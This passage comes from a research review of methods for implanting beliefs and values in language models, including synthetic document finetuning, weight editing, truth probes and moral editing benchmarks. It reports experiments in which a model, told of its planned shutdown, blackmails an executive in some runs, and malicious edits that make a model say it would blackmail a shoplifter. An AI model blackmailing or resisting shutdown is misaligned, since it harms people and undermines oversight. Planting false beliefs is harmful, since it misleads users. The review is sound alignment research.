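A new belief should change the probabilities a model assigns to related claims and leave unrelated ones unchanged. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with probes. For example, if training convinces a model that astronomers found a new planet in 2025, the model should also become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. In the post's tests, a model with 3 billion weights shifted related beliefs in the right direction, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights kept its control beliefs more stable, but its related beliefs didn't always shift much. Locate-and-edit methods also have both problems, which SDF seems to have reduced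 but not eliminated.

### Scrutiny and argument

The difference between prompting and SDF appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell substantially in the prompted models but only slightly in the SDF models.

In a typical case, the SDF model still wrote, despite this warning, that the Kansas abortion amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit both answered correctly that voters had rejected it.

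The researchers also showed models a text based on the inserted fact and asked them to find what was false in it. The SDF model for the Kansas vote wrote a confused remark about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the error at once and added that 59% had voted against the amendment. SDF did much worse with egregious facts such as the cake temperature and cubic gravity. As a group, these facts were believed much less when the model had to criticize a text containing them.

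In a third test, Claude argued against the inserted fact for several turns. The SDF models usually stood by the fact and often cited details from the synthetic documents to persuade Claude, while the prompted models often gave in. But Claude's arguments were not always strong. In the published debate with the SDF model about Kansas, Claude argued that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law so quickly, and never mentioned the real result.

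Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues inserted six of the facts into Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In the cake example, the model considered that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Across the six facts, models switched between the inserted claim and the true one partway through their reasoning at most 10% of the time, in either direction. This might reflect deep belief, but developers have also had little reason to train models to question what they know. A model trained to do so might be better at rejecting inserted facts.

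Strong evidence could still overturn an inserted belief. When the SDF model ran a web search that returned a full account of the real facts, its belief in the false one dropped substantially. But contrary evidence had a similar effect on ordinary knowledge. When Slocum and colleagues gave the original model search results that supported the false fact, it moved about as far from the truth as the SDF model had moved towards it, at most levels of plausibility.

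The researchers also tested whether the SDF models were only role-playing. They instructed an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to examine its own reasoning. They then created situations in which a false answer would harm someone. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did. This is good evidence that role-play doesn't fully explain the SDF models' answers, at least for those two categories.

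### What truth probes detect

A model might act on a claim while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary linear probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. The training set was 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company. The probe was trained on activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B at the end of each statement.

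They then applied the probe to statements about the inserted facts. The cake insertion passes this test if the probe classifies "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false. With both prompting and SDF, most facts passed, but the most egregious ones did not.

But the prompted models passed this test and then abandoned the same facts when challenged. Passing an ordinary truth probe is therefore weak evidence of lasting belief. Perhaps such probes mainly detect what a model treats as true in the current conversation. The probe was also less accurate on statements written as chat, where it classified many of the false claims as true even before any facts had been inserted.

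The adversarial probe is a much stricter test. The researchers used SDF to insert 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they did not insert, for a total of 60 topics. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The training examples included inserted falsehoods labeled "false", so the probe could learn any feature that such falsehoods share. The researchers inserted true facts as well to keep the probe from simply detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

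This probe caught most of the inserted falsehoods. It missed all the events dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The misses after the cutoff mean little, since the model had never learned anything that contradicted the documents. The other three are more impressive because SDF had to override earlier training. The researchers also trained a version of the probe without the inserted true facts. This version could also use signs of synthetic training, and it caught more of the events before the cutoff, though two still often passed as true.

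When a probe can pick out an inserted fact, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it, just as people can often tell which of their beliefs came from a newspaper and which from school without doubting either. Slocum and colleagues examined the probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into often interpretable features. One group of features responded to things being normal or conventional, and their activity made the probe more likely to classify a statement as true. The synthetic documents described their claims as surprising far more often than ordinary web pages do, probably because the model that wrote them knew the claims were odd. The probe may therefore have detected this style of writing.

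The probe also relied on features for conspiracy theories, false statements and "what if" scenarios, which point more towards disbelief. Any truth probe can be expected to use features for false statements, but the "what if" features suggest that a model may represent some inserted facts partly as suppositions.

A fact that a linear probe fails to detect could still differ from ordinary knowledge in a more complicated way, because the probe can only find differences that lie along a single direction in the activations. Subtle facts, such as the one about Roman concrete, are the hardest to classify because models generally defended them in debate but the adversarial probe could detect them.

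### Why documents work better than edits

Slocum and colleagues got strong results from SDF with a LoRA addition of rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit, when they trained it on the documents ten times. The two changes aren't equivalent, because ROME changes only one layer. Still, a mathematically simple change to the weights can carry a fairly deep belief if the training is right, so SDF's advantage may not come simply from changing more weights.

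Variety among the documents seems to matter. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. When the documents had little variety, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but it was much worse at using the claim in tasks and estimates. This is probably because a model that sees the claim in recipes, equipment manuals and safety rules is trained to connect it to other topics. Locate-and-edit methods usually use a single sentence stating the claim, with nothing about its consequences.

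The model usually came to believe a fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. More documents helped with egregious facts. In one test, Slocum and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000. This worked about as well for plausible facts, but belief in the claim about "ignore" comments was 50% instead of 80%.

How credible the documents seemed had little effect on whether the model believed them. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing all names, made no difference. The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Belief dropped only for egregious facts, although the model easily recognized the notice when asked about it.

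Training the model to pretend did prevent belief. In that experiment, the model trained on conversations that included an instruction to act as if the false facts were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. Their explanation is that the training changed how the model plays a role but did not change its normal answers. Inserted values would carry the same risk, because a model could learn to play an assistant who keeps promises without becoming more likely to keep them in other settings.

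The probability the original model assigned to a claim was also a good predictor of success. Slocum and colleagues measured this as the probability it gave to the false option in two-choice questions, which explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests.

### How fair the comparison is

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this study. It needs a short subject and a short object, but the researchers wanted to insert whole stories. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is compact but doesn't identify the amendment, while "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment" is a long subject that makes the key vector noisy. Many claims in a story also share a subject. Duan and colleagues found that edits to the same subject overwrite each other in ROME and MEMIT, and AlphaEdit obtains its keys the same way. The researchers also used only 20,000 Wikipedia samples to estimate which directions to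 protect, while the original AlphaEdit paper used 100,000.

Slocum and colleagues also tried using AlphaEdit on many rewordings of each claim, but this didn't consistently improve its results. The study is therefore good evidence that AlphaEdit can't insert a detailed story, but weaker evidence about how deeply it can insert one simple fact. The RippleEdits benchmark, described earlier, tests simple facts in AlphaEdit's own format, and AlphaEdit also did poorly on most of the benchmark's questions that require an inference.

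The researchers also improved SDF using the same model and kinds of test that they report, which gave it an advantage. Its scores on the harder multiple-choice and comparison tests were up to 20 points lower on some other model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. But belief stayed level or rose as model size increased from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and a variant that used synthetic conversations worked very well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study.

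A more basic objection is that all these tests might detect habits that merely resemble belief. A model that has read 40,000 documents about a topic has plenty of material for defending a claim in a debate, whether or not it treats the claim as true. The experiments with pretending and harmful answers make this less likely, as do the three events that the adversarial probe failed to detect. By Dennett's behavioural standard, a habit that works across tasks, languages and arguments would already be a belief. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the evidence is more mixed, because most of the inserted facts remain detectably different inside the model.

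The weakness with egregiously false facts is the most important limit for an alignment tool. A developer who wants to change a value may be working against something the model learned from millions of pages, and no one knows whether implanting a new value would be more like implanting a plausible fact or an egregiously false one. Slocum and colleagues say their work doesn't cover moral or other normative beliefs.

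### Facts in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF. Each training example is a tag containing a fact, followed by a document that assumes the fact is true. After seeing many different facts, the model should learn the general rule that whatever is in the tag is true.

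The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. For facts that were not in the training data, the rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The rate rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of training facts.

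These figures probably overstate how well the method works, since the same language model wrote the training facts and the test facts. On facts from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 with 100 training facts and 0.6 with 4,000. In that comparison, Sutradhar and Roger also give rates for their own test facts, about 0.54 and 0.76, that are lower than the figures above, so the upward trend is more certain than the exact values.

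The new facts were also less robust than those from ordinary SDF. When a user twice insisted that a claim was wrong, the prompt-conditioned model kept to it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model and a higher rate for ordinary SDF. The larger Qwen3.6-27B mostly learned to follow the tag. It acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2 because it nearly always named the prompt as its source.

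Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. This brought the belief rate up to that of ordinary SDF on some tests. However, it trained the model directly on the behaviour that the belief rate measures, so the model may only have learned not to mention the tag.

They therefore looked inside the model with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It works like the logit lens that Xie and colleagues used on edited facts, but first multiplies the internal vector h by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change in h would alter the final vector:

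token scores = output step(J × h)

This gives a clearer picture of which words an activation in a middle layer is pushing towards. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the average counts at the end of the tag:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
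| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

By this measure, the prompt-conditioned model doesn't mark a false fact in the tag as false, and ordinary SDF removes that mark only for the fact it inserted. The ordinary SDF result independently supports Slocum and colleagues, because nobody trained the lens to separate true from false.

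The evidence for prompt-conditioned SDF is weaker. Training also reduced the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may have become less likely to register falsehoods in its instructions, tagged or not. Before reinforcement learning, the count also didn't predict which facts the model would hold on to under pressure (correlation 0.03).

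The study also includes a small test of behavior, in which Qwen3.6-27B played an email assistant that discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sutradhar and Roger gave the prompt-conditioned model, after reinforcement learning, the goal of putting practical results above ethics. The model blackmailed the executive in 23 of 60 runs when the goal was an instruction in the system prompt, but in only 14 of 60 when the tag stated it as a fact about the assistant, close to the 11 of 60 without any goal. Stating the goal as a fact was therefore much less effective than giving it as an instruction. However, tagged facts had been least effective in this member of the model family, so a more deeply inserted proposition might have had a larger effect.

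### Telling real things from invented ones

SDF also has side effects. Models sometimes bring up the inserted fact where it doesn't belong. One model trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval mentioned Relyvrio when asked for advice on careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues greatly reduced this with the web pages and the marker, but even their final models mentioned inserted topics somewhat more often than the original did. When Wang and colleagues trained models on false instructions for making drugs and weapons, general ability hardly changed, but the models became slightly less safe, and their score on a test of harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

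Sutradhar and Roger discovered a less obvious problem. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and computed

P(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

from the probabilities for the next word. The test used 24 real things and 24 names that the researchers had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. They call the difference between the two averages reality separation, which is 1 for a model that tells them apart perfectly and 0 for one that can't do it at all.

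| Model | P(real) for real things | P(real) for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The row for ordinary SDF is an average over 25 models, each trained on a single false fact. None had seen orrenite or the Ondari River in training, yet they put the chance that such names were real at about one in three. They did much better with famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. None of the models showed a loss of ability on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

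Synthetic documents are full of invented researchers, institutes and studies, so training on them probably teaches the model that an unfamiliar name in a confidently written text refers to something real. Sutradhar and Roger trained each of these models on 10,000 documents, apparently without mixing in ordinary web pages as Slocum and colleagues do, so the full method might do less harm.

Documents about values would have the same problem, because they too would describe invented employees, policies and incidents.

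## Experiments that edit moral judgements in the weights

Few researchers have applied direct editing to moral content, and those who have measure success in different ways. Some check which word a model uses to complete a moral sentence, while others ask what it would do in a described situation or check whether it refuses harmful requests. No study in this section tests an edited model on real tasks, so most of the evidence is about stated judgements rather than behaviour.

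### Calling cheating creative

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) adapted the format of CounterFact to moral judgements. Ripa and Davies ran their experiments in 2024, mostly on GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote over 1,200 edits in four ethical frameworks: deontology (following rules), utilitarianism (effects on everyone's wellbeing), virtue ethics (good character) and care ethics (caring relationships).

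Each edit has an action, a verb and a judgement in place of a subject, a relation and an object. One edit changes what "Cheating on an exam" illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". Another changes what "Keeping promises" demonstrates from "reliability" to "self-rigidity". The new judgements are deliberately odd. Ripa and Davies argue that language models already respond fairly ethically in most situations, so an editor that can move them away from their usual answers should also work for the changes a developer would want.

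For each edit, the researchers reworded the verb in ten ways ("cheating showcases") and the action in ten ways ("bending the rules during an exam"). These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Edited prompt | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| In-context editing | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
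| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

ROME's score drops from 0.79 to 0.27 because ROME reads its key vector at the last token of the action. Rewording the verb leaves the key unchanged, but when "Stealing from a store" becomes "Taking goods without payment", the key comes from "payment" instead of "store", and the edit may hardly apply. MEMIT had the same weakness when it made 300 edits at once, scoring 0.80 on reworded verbs and 0.26 on reworded actions. A larger model helped somewhat. On a smaller set of broadly worded actions, ROME scored 0.47 on reworded actions with Llama 2 7B and 0.30 with GPT-2 XL.

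Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did better because moral reasoning is more spread out over a model's weights than factual knowledge is. Their experiment can't show this because it includes no facts for comparison. As described earlier, ROME also has trouble with facts when the subject is called by a different name. Moral edits may face this problem more often, because there are many more ways to describe cheating than to name a country.

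LoRA's high scores could also mean that the model now writes "creativity" too readily. Ripa and Davies tested for side effects by measuring how much the probability of a word changed in prompts about other actions. The change was close to zero for every method, but this is weak evidence if the word had almost no probability to begin with. They acknowledge that this test is limited. In care ethics and virtue ethics, GPT-2 XL also gave the old and new judgements similar probabilities before editing, so many of the edits didn't have to overcome a clear preference.

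Ripa and Davies conclude that editing can effectively alter a model's moral outlook. On a favourable reading of their results, ROME can at least insert a moral sentence as reliably as a factual one, and LoRA can make the new judgement hold for most rewordings of the sentence.

I think the main problem is that these edits may change only which words the model associates with each other. Cheating can be both dishonest and creative, so a model could learn to call cheating creative without judging it any less wrong. Another edit replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as the thing that "funding wildlife conservation" protects. Conservation can plausibly protect both, and neither claim is a moral judgement. Ripa and Davies did not test whether an edited model would advise a student to cheat or would itself cheat on a task.

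### Answers about what an agent would do

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, target conduct more directly. They use the term "behavior editing" for edits that change either the model's verdict on an action or what it would do in a situation. For example, they ask a model how it would behave as a security guard who witnesses shoplifting. Before a malicious edit, the model answers that it would stop the shoplifter and contact the authorities, but afterwards it answers that it would blackmail the shoplifter. In another example, a benevolent edit changes the model's answer as a soldier from throwing a grenade at a sniper near civilians to avoiding actions that endanger them.

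The BehaviorBench benchmark has 1,001 scenarios, drawn from ten datasets and divided into three tiers. The first tests whether a model recognizes everyday social norms, the second whether it judges fairly clear cases correctly, and the third how it handles dilemmas. ROME and a finetuning method, FT-M, were highly effective at changing answers towards either benevolent or malicious behaviour. The researchers couldn't edit the weights of proprietary models, so they put the desired behaviour in the prompt. This worked much better for benevolent behaviour than for malicious behaviour, which newer models often resisted.

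The efficacy score covers the edited scenario, so it resembles the first column of the CounterMoral table. The format also suits ROME, because GPT-4.1 condensed each dilemma into a short phrase, such as "discussing group project contributions", and the question had to contain that exact phrase, whereas situations in real work don't come with fixed labels.

Huang and colleagues also made single edits and tested the model on other scenarios. Its accuracy on moral questions often changed substantially, which they interpret as a shift in the model's global moral alignment. Answers about justice and virtue changed most, while those about deontology were more stable. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that inserting one biased sentence could reduce a model's overall fairness.

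The study defines a successful edit as one that leaves every answer outside the edited scenario unchanged. A global shift is therefore a failure of specificity, even though improving a model's conduct everywhere with one edit would make alignment much easier. A developer who corrects one judgement about shoplifting doesn't want an unknown number of others to change with it.

The shift may not be a change in moral judgement, either. In many of the datasets, the model judges whether an action is acceptable, and half the actions are good and half are bad. A model that started to call every action acceptable would get about half of these right, so its morals would appear worse when it had only become biased towards one answer. Scoring good and bad actions separately would help to distinguish this bias from a moral change.

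The labels in the third tier are also debatable. In one dilemma, a family asks a doctor to end the suffering of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The dataset labels refusing as good and euthanasia as bad. Unedited models were less accurate on this tier. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tier's difficulty, but some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

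General abilities seemed to survive single edits. Llama 3 8B averaged 61.8% accuracy on yes-or-no knowledge questions after malicious ROME edits, compared with 62.2% before. Its score on a mathematics test stayed at 99.6%, but this is implausibly high for such a small model answering without written reasoning, so the test may not be a good check for damage.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text. A model that writes that it would blackmail a shoplifter might not do so if it had the chance. Their results are therefore about stated judgements and intentions, although the paper describes them as behaviour.

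### Personality and toxicity

Like values, personality traits should show up in many situations that an edit never mentions. In *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's opinions on a topic express extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. For instance, a neurotic opinion of the band Coldplay might mention feeling overwhelmed by the hype.

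After MEND edits to a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, a classifier detected the intended trait in 29.8% of the coherent answers, about the rate expected from guessing among three traits. Putting examples in the prompt instead gave a rate of 72.0%. Yet MEND did slightly better than the prompt on the usual kind of efficacy score, which uses the probabilities of prewritten answers. Such scores can therefore be misleading for opinions as well as for facts.

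Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, had more success by using "I" as the subject of a ROME-style edit. One edit makes the model complete "I usually feel more persuaded by" with "factual" instead of "emotionally". They made 12 edits for each trait, then tested the model on a different task, replying to people describing emotional experiences. GPT-4o judged how often the replies expressed the trait. For a preference for thinking over feeling, the rate rose from 36.5% to 62.0% in a small Qwen model, but only from 38.1% to 44.4% in Mistral 7B. With a prompt alone, Mistral reached 58.5%.

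This is some evidence that rank-one edits can affect how a model talks in new situations. A value edit with "I" as its subject might also avoid the problem with reworded actions, since "I" appears whatever the model is discussing. However, the model also writes "I" in many sentences unrelated to the value, and an agent may not write it at all when it sends a command or edits a file.

In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) changed a model's activations instead of its weights. For each new token, their method pushes the vectors in the model's layers across the boundary that a linear probe learned between personalities. This changed the model's personality even when the prompt explicitly asked for a different one, and it worked better than MEND. The new personality lasts only as long as the intervention, because the weights stay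 the same.

Work on toxicity comes closer to testing a chatbot's behaviour, because it edits how the chatbot responds to harmful requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, left out ROME and MEMIT because those methods need a clear subject, which harmful requests often lack. Their method, DINM, starts from one harmful request with a safe and an unsafe response. It finds the layer where the two responses differ most, then trains one weight matrix there to make the safe response more likely.

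The researchers tested the edited models on other harmful questions, combined with other prompts designed to get around safety training. The share of safe responses rose from 21.2% to 77.5% in Llama 2 7B and from 48.7% to 93.6% in Mistral 7B. DINM generalized far better here than ROME did with moral sentences. But part of the improvement comes from an instruction that DINM adds to the end of every question. Mistral's average score across all the safety tests was about 46% originally, 72% with the instruction alone, 80% with the weight change alone and 97% with both.

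The edit also affected answers to unrelated questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually responded with an apology and a statement that they had no opinions or biases. The edit may have mostly made the models more likely to refuse, without improving their judgement of what is harmful. Wang and colleagues propose that DINM partly erases the source of toxicity, but their measure of toxicity in the edited weights fell by only 2.7%.

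*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) instead treats toxicity as a set of directions inside the model. It compares the model's internal vectors for toxic and non-toxic text, sets aside the directions that reflect ordinary language, and removes the rest from the weights. This method could suppress a whole category of output, but it couldn't express a priority, such as that keeping a promise outweighs helping two more people but not ten more, because a priority depends on comparing two considerations.

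### A promise against a larger benefit

Ji edits this kind of priority in small models designed for the purpose. In one test case, a community group can run only one of two workshops. It has promised to run workshop A, which would serve two people, but workshop B would serve five and nobody has been promised it. The unedited model chooses A, and the edit should make it choose B.

The first model is the small classifier described earlier. It receives the descriptions of the workshops and a signal for the question it should answer, and its first layer computes

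tanh(Wx + u + a)

where x encodes the descriptions, W and a are learned weights, and u is a column of weights that depends only on the question. Ji's edit replaced the column for "Which option should the group choose?" with a copy of the column for "Which option helps more people?", so the edited model must answer the first question exactly as it used to answer the second.

In a simple test after the edit, all 12 trained copies of the model chose the larger workshop in every conflict. Random weight changes of the same size produced the intended switch in only 0.3% of conflicts, so the result wasn't due to general disruption of the model.

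Ji calls this edit task substitution because the model has stopped considering promises instead of giving them less weight. Under the conditional target described earlier, a promise should be broken only if at least three more people benefit. Given a promised workshop for four people and an unpromised one for five, the edited model wrongly switches to the unpromised one, even though only one more person benefits.

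The second model scores a workshop by adding a weight for the commitment to the number of people, so an edit can treat ordinary promises and formal pledges differently. With the original weight of about 12, a workshop promised to three people scores about 15 and beats an unpromised workshop for six. After Ji lowers the weight of an ordinary promise to 2.5, the promised workshop scores 5.5, which beats a workshop for five but loses to one for six. A formal pledge gets a new weight of 4.5, which raises the score to 7.5, so the pledged workshop should beat one for six and lose to one for eight. One of the trained models made all four of these choices.

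The next table compares this edit with others. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model made the wanted choice whichever workshop came first:

| Model | Ordinary promise: keep (1–2 more people) | Ordinary promise: switch (3–6 more) | Formal pledge: keep (1–4 more) | Formal pledge: switch (5–6 more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary weight changed | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
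| Both weights changed | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Task substitution | 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Random change of equal size | 56.7 | 47.5 | 97.9 | 6.7 |

Changing both weights gives the same scores as task substitution in the two "switch" columns. Only the cases where the model should keep the promise show whether it has a new priority or is answering a new question.

Even this clean edit had a consequence Ji hadn't asked for. The new weights differ by exactly two, so a formal pledge to help four people now ties with an ordinary promise to help six. The model breaks ties by choosing whichever workshop comes first, so the edit made its choice depend on the order of the options in 36 cases where it hadn't before. A developer who specified only how promises compare with unpromised benefits could easily miss this.

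These experiments show how to test an edit well, but they are weak evidence that anyone can edit values in a large language model. An ordinary language model has no known equivalent of the two weights, and Ji trained the second model explicitly to identify commitments and count people. The outputs are also choices between A and B in short written scenarios, so they are closer to stated judgements than to behaviour.

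### Cases that should change and cases that should not

Ji's results suggest a better way to test edits to moral priorities, which is to place cases that should change next to similar cases that should not. Suppose the office assistant currently helps whichever group of colleagues is larger, and a developer wants it to keep a promise unless at least five more people would benefit from breaking it. A test could include the following:

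| Kind of case | Example | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict that should change | One colleague has a promised report due, and three others want help | Helped the three before, finishes the report after |
| Conflict that should not change | One colleague has a promised report due, and ten others want help | Helps the ten before and after |
| No conflict | The assistant promised help to three colleagues, and one other asks for it | Helps the three before and after |
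| Factual question | "Whom did you promise a report?" | Same correct answer before and after |
| Changed order | The same requests arrive in a different order | Same choice as in the original order |

The factual questions matter because an edit can produce the right choice for the wrong reason. In one of Ji's earlier experiments, a single step of ordinary gradient training switched the model's choice to the larger group in 97.9% of conflicts, but also lowered its accuracy at identifying the larger group from 100% to 85.2%.

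Neither CounterMoral nor BehaviorBench includes pairs of similar cases that fall on opposite sides of a boundary. CounterMoral tests for side effects only on other actions, so it can't show whether an edit about promises also changes judgements about cases that should be exceptions. A change in overall accuracy on BehaviorBench doesn't show which judgements should have changed.

Ji also proposes a blinded version for small language models that read full prompts. A separate AI agent would receive the model's weights and a description of the desired priority. It would then have to commit to an edit, and to a prediction of which choices would change, before anyone scored the hidden test cases. These cases would include new settings, such as volunteer sessions instead of workshops. Results for factual questions and unchanged cases could fall by at most five percentage points.

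This test hasn't been run because the models weren't reliable enough to edit. Ji required at least 90% on every measure before editing, and none of three development attempts reached it. In the third, models trained directly on the conditional priority made 55.6% of the switches they should have made and kept 66.7% of the promises they should have kept. When the prompt format changed, models trained to put commitments first did so consistently in only 33.3% of conflicts, so the priority depended too much on wording to give an edit a stable target.

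## Whether inserted propositions about values change conduct

Researchers who test conduct, not just stated judgements, have mostly inserted propositions by training models on documents or conversations. Their results depend heavily on what the proposition is about.

### Beliefs, desires and actions

Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that a belief leads to action only when combined with a desire. Suppose the office assistant from the earlier example is trained to believe that broken promises damage trust between colleagues. This belief gives it a new reason to finish the promised report by noon if it already aims to protect that trust. But if it aims only to complete as many requests as possible, it can accept the claim and still drop the report.

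A developer could instead insert a claim about what someone wants, such as that the assistant's managers reward it for keeping promises. This should affect an assistant that aims to please its managers. The developer could also insert a description of the assistant itself as one that keeps its promises. Language models learn in pretraining to write as many different characters, so this description might change which character the model plays, and therefore its goals.

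Even the right belief and the right aim don't guarantee the right action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured this in a puzzle with no moral content. The open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then computed a gap for each move:

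gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move the model made)

Both terms are averages over the positions the model might be in, weighted by the probabilities from the probe. If the best move is worth 2.0 and the model makes one worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probes read the model's position less accurately after reasoning, so a more accurate representation of position doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In three failures the researchers selected, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

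### Stated values and advice

Models also depart from values that nobody inserted. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. In each situation, a model first rated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. It then wrote the advice, either at once or after four steps of written reasoning, and another language model labelled the values in that advice.

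The match between ratings and advice is a score (macro-F1) that counts the three labels equally, with 1 for a perfect match. These are the results on 500 of the situations:

| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

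Reasoning made the advice match the stated values less closely in three of the four models. Rewriting the finished advice improved the match more reliably than correcting the reasoning did.

The scores probably overstate the gap. Good advice about a job offer can't cover ten values, and the score counts an omitted value as neutral. The labelling model also agreed with human labels only fairly well (a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). And advice is still text, so the study provides little evidence about what a model would do with tools. But the ratings predicted the advice poorly even though both concerned the same situation. A developer who checks an inserted value by having the model rate its importance is therefore relying on weak evidence.

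### Facts from documents and opinions from conversations

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested two ways of inserting content into models and looked for effects on other tasks. In the first experiment, the researchers trained models on multi-turn conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. They then tested the models with direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a task that measures gender bias. The political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected the gender-bias task.

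The second experiment used SDF to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions on those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

The paper concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than inserting beliefs as facts, as the distinction between belief and desire would predict. A model that learns more about conditions on factory farms has no reason to suggest a different recipe unless it already gives some weight to animals' welfare, whereas training on conversations that take political sides teaches it what to favour.

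But the two experiments also differ in topic, format and downstream task, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Format is probably not the whole explanation. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic chats can insert facts roughly as well as documents can, as long as the model trains on the user's messages too. The usual practice of training only on the assistant's replies worked less well.

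Another possibility is that the models had learned the facts but didn't retrieve them during the task. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, call this one of the biggest problems in their work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Their models answered direct questions about an inserted fact correctly, but the fact had no effect on their reasoning or actions in a test. Recall improved when the researchers removed the marker and the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues add to stop models from mentioning inserted facts everywhere. It also improved when the documents resembled the test. For example, a document about rewriting TypeScript services under European rules could influence a coding task even if a general one about European regulators preferring cautious programming might not.

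So a developer has to choose between a belief that the model applies too broadly and one that it applies too narrowly. The choice is harder for values than for facts about cakes, because a value should affect the model's behavior even in situations that look nothing like the training documents.

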